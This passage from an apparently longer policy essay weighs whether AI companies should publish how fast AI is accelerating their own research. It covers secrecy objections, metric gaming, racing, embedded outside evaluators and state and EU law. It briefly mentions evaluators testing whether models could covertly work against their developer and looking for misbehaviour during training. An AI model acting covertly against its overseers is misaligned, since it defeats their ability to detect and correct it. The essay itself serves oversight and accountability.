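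Fixed dates would remove that option and make silence informative. A missed deadline would prompt questions, but when a company reports whenever it likes, nobody can tell why it has said nothing for five months.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic's existing plan to publish a risk report every three to six months, under a policy the company can change at any time. The August report came out on schedule but still obscured how close Anthropic was to its threshold, so the third premise needs to include fixed definitions and ranges as well as fixed dates.

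A schedule may also have a legal advantage. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company is in a quiet period until 14 December, during which US securities law makes new disclosures risky. Shareholders could also ask why a figure Anthropic already had was missing from its prospectus. But US securities rules have a safe harbour for factual business information that a company has regularly released in the same form. A series already running before the share sale might have qualified, but a new one probably can't.

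Annual publication is too infrequent. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries back, needed an update nine months after its first edition. In that time, reasoning models had gone from a recent development to a routine tool. With progress at 1.9x its earlier rate, the gap between annual editions would contain almost two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

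### Secrecy and the roadmap for rivals

The most serious objection comes from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who defended the company's redactions to METR's report. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, he says that sharing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would be commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He calls this a trade-off and thinks Anthropic made the right choice, but says the company is still assessing it.

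The roadmap argument is stronger than the commercial one because it rests on the same concern as the case for publication. Suppose most of Anthropic's gain came from one kind of experiment that agents run well. Even without Anthropic's code, a rival could save months of failed attempts just by knowing which of twenty research directions had worked. Publishing the evidence would then speed up the progress that the metric is supposed to warn people about, and no one could take the information back.

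OpenAI, by contrast, published its perplexity scores. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes them as data that companies typically guard as trade secrets. Pachocki concedes that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its own model, MAI-2 Base. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI's decision shows such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, and he wants Anthropic to release its equivalent scores.

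Calvin is probably right about scores, since a perplexity score shows how good a model is without revealing how the company improved it. But his argument doesn't extend to the causes of the speed-up. McCandlish defended removing evidence about those causes, while Anthropic let METR publish the 1.9x figure. Secrecy is therefore a serious objection to publishing what caused the speed-up, but only a weak one to publishing its rate.

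There are three ways to reduce the risk. The first is to publish ratios and indices, as Example AI does. This works until someone learns one of the absolute amounts. If a newspaper finds out that a company used 100,000 chips for experiments in 2025, rivals can work out from an index of 240 that it now uses the equivalent of 240,000.

The second is delay, since a research direction that gave a company an advantage a year ago may be common knowledge today. But delay also gives the public less time to respond, which matters more when progress is fast. If progress has doubled in speed, a six-month-old figure leaves out as much progress as used to take a year. It would make sense to publish the rate promptly and the inputs later, since safeguards have to respond to the rate.

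The third option is to show the full evidence only to auditors. It works best for attribution, because the auditors would give the public an estimate of AI's share based on the records. Readers would still have to trust the auditors, as they now have to trust METR.

### Gaming and false precision

Companies would try to influence any number that regulators or investors cared about. A company could lower its model's perplexity on code by training on more code, even if the model got no better at anything else. If perplexity became a legal limit, the company could also focus on improvements that don't lower it. Pachocki himself points out that reasoning at length makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

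Publishing several series makes the figures harder to game, and it also reveals progress that a single series can miss. According to Mowshowitz, the perplexity chart shows little difference between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason, and Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast. Perplexity alone would have shown hardly any progress until 2026, when pretraining improved in a way that the index alone would not have revealed.

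Perplexity also illustrates the problem of false precision. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a score above zero, and nobody knows how far above. Pachocki warns that as models approach this floor, small gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. One could allow for this by measuring what fraction of the remaining distance to the floor a company covers. Suppose its score falls from 0.90 to 0.80 in one year and to 0.70 in the next:

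| How progress is measured | Rate ratio in the second year |
|---|---|
| Fall in the score itself | 1x |
| Fraction of the distance covered, if the floor is 0 | 1.1x |
| The same, if the floor is 0.5 | 1.4x |
| The same, if the floor is 0.6 | 1.7x |

The last three rows compare logarithms of the remaining distance. Even if the scores were accurate to three decimal places, the rate ratio could fall anywhere in this range. The held-out data behind OpenAI's chart are also limited, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

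Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each one divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well. If one company's software splits it into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the same performance gives scores of 0.80 and 1.00. Microsoft could avoid this because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that companies report bits per byte instead:

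bits per byte = log-perplexity × tokens / (bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example then score 0.29 (counting one byte per character). But the companies would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on.

These are good reasons to publish ranges and to avoid ranking companies by a single score, but weaker reasons to publish nothing, because the companies already use these numbers to make decisions.

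### Racing and overreaction

A published rate might also encourage a race. If a company's directors read that a rival is improving twice as fast as before, they may buy more chips, give their agents more freedom or spend less time on testing. Investors could add to the pressure. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic told investors that its chief executive's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

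Publication could also slow a race if companies have been overestimating their rivals' progress, though it might speed one up if they have been underestimating it. No one has tested this. Companies already learn a good deal from each other's released models, so a published series would probably give the public and regulators more new information than it would give competitors.

If the companies agreed to slow down together, a shared measure would be close to essential, since each would want evidence that the others were keeping their word. This is Pachocki's reason for publishing. The measure could then help to hold back a race, but without an agreement it could spur one, so the objection is strongest now, while the companies have no common limit.

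The public may overreact too. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to rules against using AI to improve AI, even in harmless ways. METR's report and Anthropic's filing came out within days of each other, and some people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill. Regular publication would probably make each figure less dramatic, because readers could compare it with earlier quarters.

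The benefits of publishing the rate on a schedule probably outweigh the drawbacks. The companies already have the figures, and OpenAI has published some of them without revealing its methods. The case for publishing detailed evidence about the causes is much weaker, because the roadmap objection still applies. Someone outside the company needs to check that evidence in private.

### What each kind of checker can see

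| Form of checking | What the checker sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | only what the company publishes | the company |
| Invited review | records the company shares to answer a set question | the checker, after the company's redactions |
| Embedded evaluator (Anthropic's terms for METR) | roughly what the company's own risk staff see | the checker, with narrow redactions |
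| Scoped assessment (OpenAI's pilots) | material that both sides agree on for each project | the assessor, within agreed limits |
| Statutory audit | whatever the law entitles the auditor to see | the law or the regulator |
| Legislative subpoena | the documents that legislators demand | the legislature |

Invited reviews can be critical, as the review of Anthropic's February risk report was. METR had sent the company more than two dozen questions and seen a draft of its internal review. But the company decides whether to invite reviewers, what to ask them and when.

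### Embedded evaluators since September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Negotiations were difficult. Both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

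In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the things Anthropic may redact. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

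These terms are much better for measuring acceleration than those of METR's earlier investigation, which McCandlish says was separate. If METR repeated that work as an embedded evaluator, the published terms would let Anthropic remove a description of a new network design, but it would have more trouble justifying the removal of a yearly figure for gains in training efficiency. A second METR report on Anthropic's pace would show how narrow the redactions are in practice.

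METR is the only evaluator in the highest of the three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.

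Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right about a full audit, but measuring the pace of progress is a smaller job. METR's investigation took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter would take about 35% of the 78 person-weeks that six people have. It should take less once the method is settled, though they would still depend on Anthropic's staff for some of the data.

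Unlike a bank, Anthropic can also choose its examiner. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids that conflict because it relies on donations, but Anthropic still chose it.

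OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the first projects:

- Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could work against the company's intentions without being noticed.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
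- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

All four are useful, but none concerns the pace of progress. Mowshowitz also thinks the arrangement gives assessors much less than employee-level access, because the projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired make the same complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access that he thinks Altman had already promised.

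OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Under a similar restriction on employees' statements, METR might have been unable to publish much of what it learned in its interviews at Anthropic, including that AI mostly helps as an assistant.

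### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union requires companies to measure acceleration, but some already cover internal models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Each developer must also send a summary of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

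California's SB 53 already provides for regular confidential reports about internal use, although the company decides how to assess the risk. Legislators could add a defined rate ratio to these reports and require the company to publish that one figure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 in many respects and also concentrates on catastrophic risks and safety incidents.

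The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models mainly once a company puts them on the market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice have to consider the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, and to estimate when they will develop a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have. That estimate depends on the rate of progress, but the Code does not require companies to publish the rate or calculate it in a standard way.

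The White House accord of September 2026 commits Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies to using independent external auditors, but it is voluntary. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If they do, a company can meet its commitments without letting any auditor measure how fast its models are improving.

OpenAI favours mandatory reporting, and Pachocki has suggested that voluntary safety frameworks may need to become mandatory standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved. A legal duty would reduce the competitive disadvantage of publishing, since every large developer would have to reveal the same things. It would also let a regulator choose the auditor and limit redactions. The main difficulty is that definitions written into law are slow to change. Legislators could avoid this by setting the duty and the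 dates in the statute and leaving a regulator to update the tests.

Congress could act sooner by issuing a subpoena. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that it should demand METR's full report. Legislators could read the evidence behind the 80% estimate, but they might also leak or publish the details that McCandlish wants to keep from rivals. A subpoena would also get them only existing records. To follow the rate from quarter to quarter, they would have to keep issuing subpoenas or pass a law that requires regular reports.
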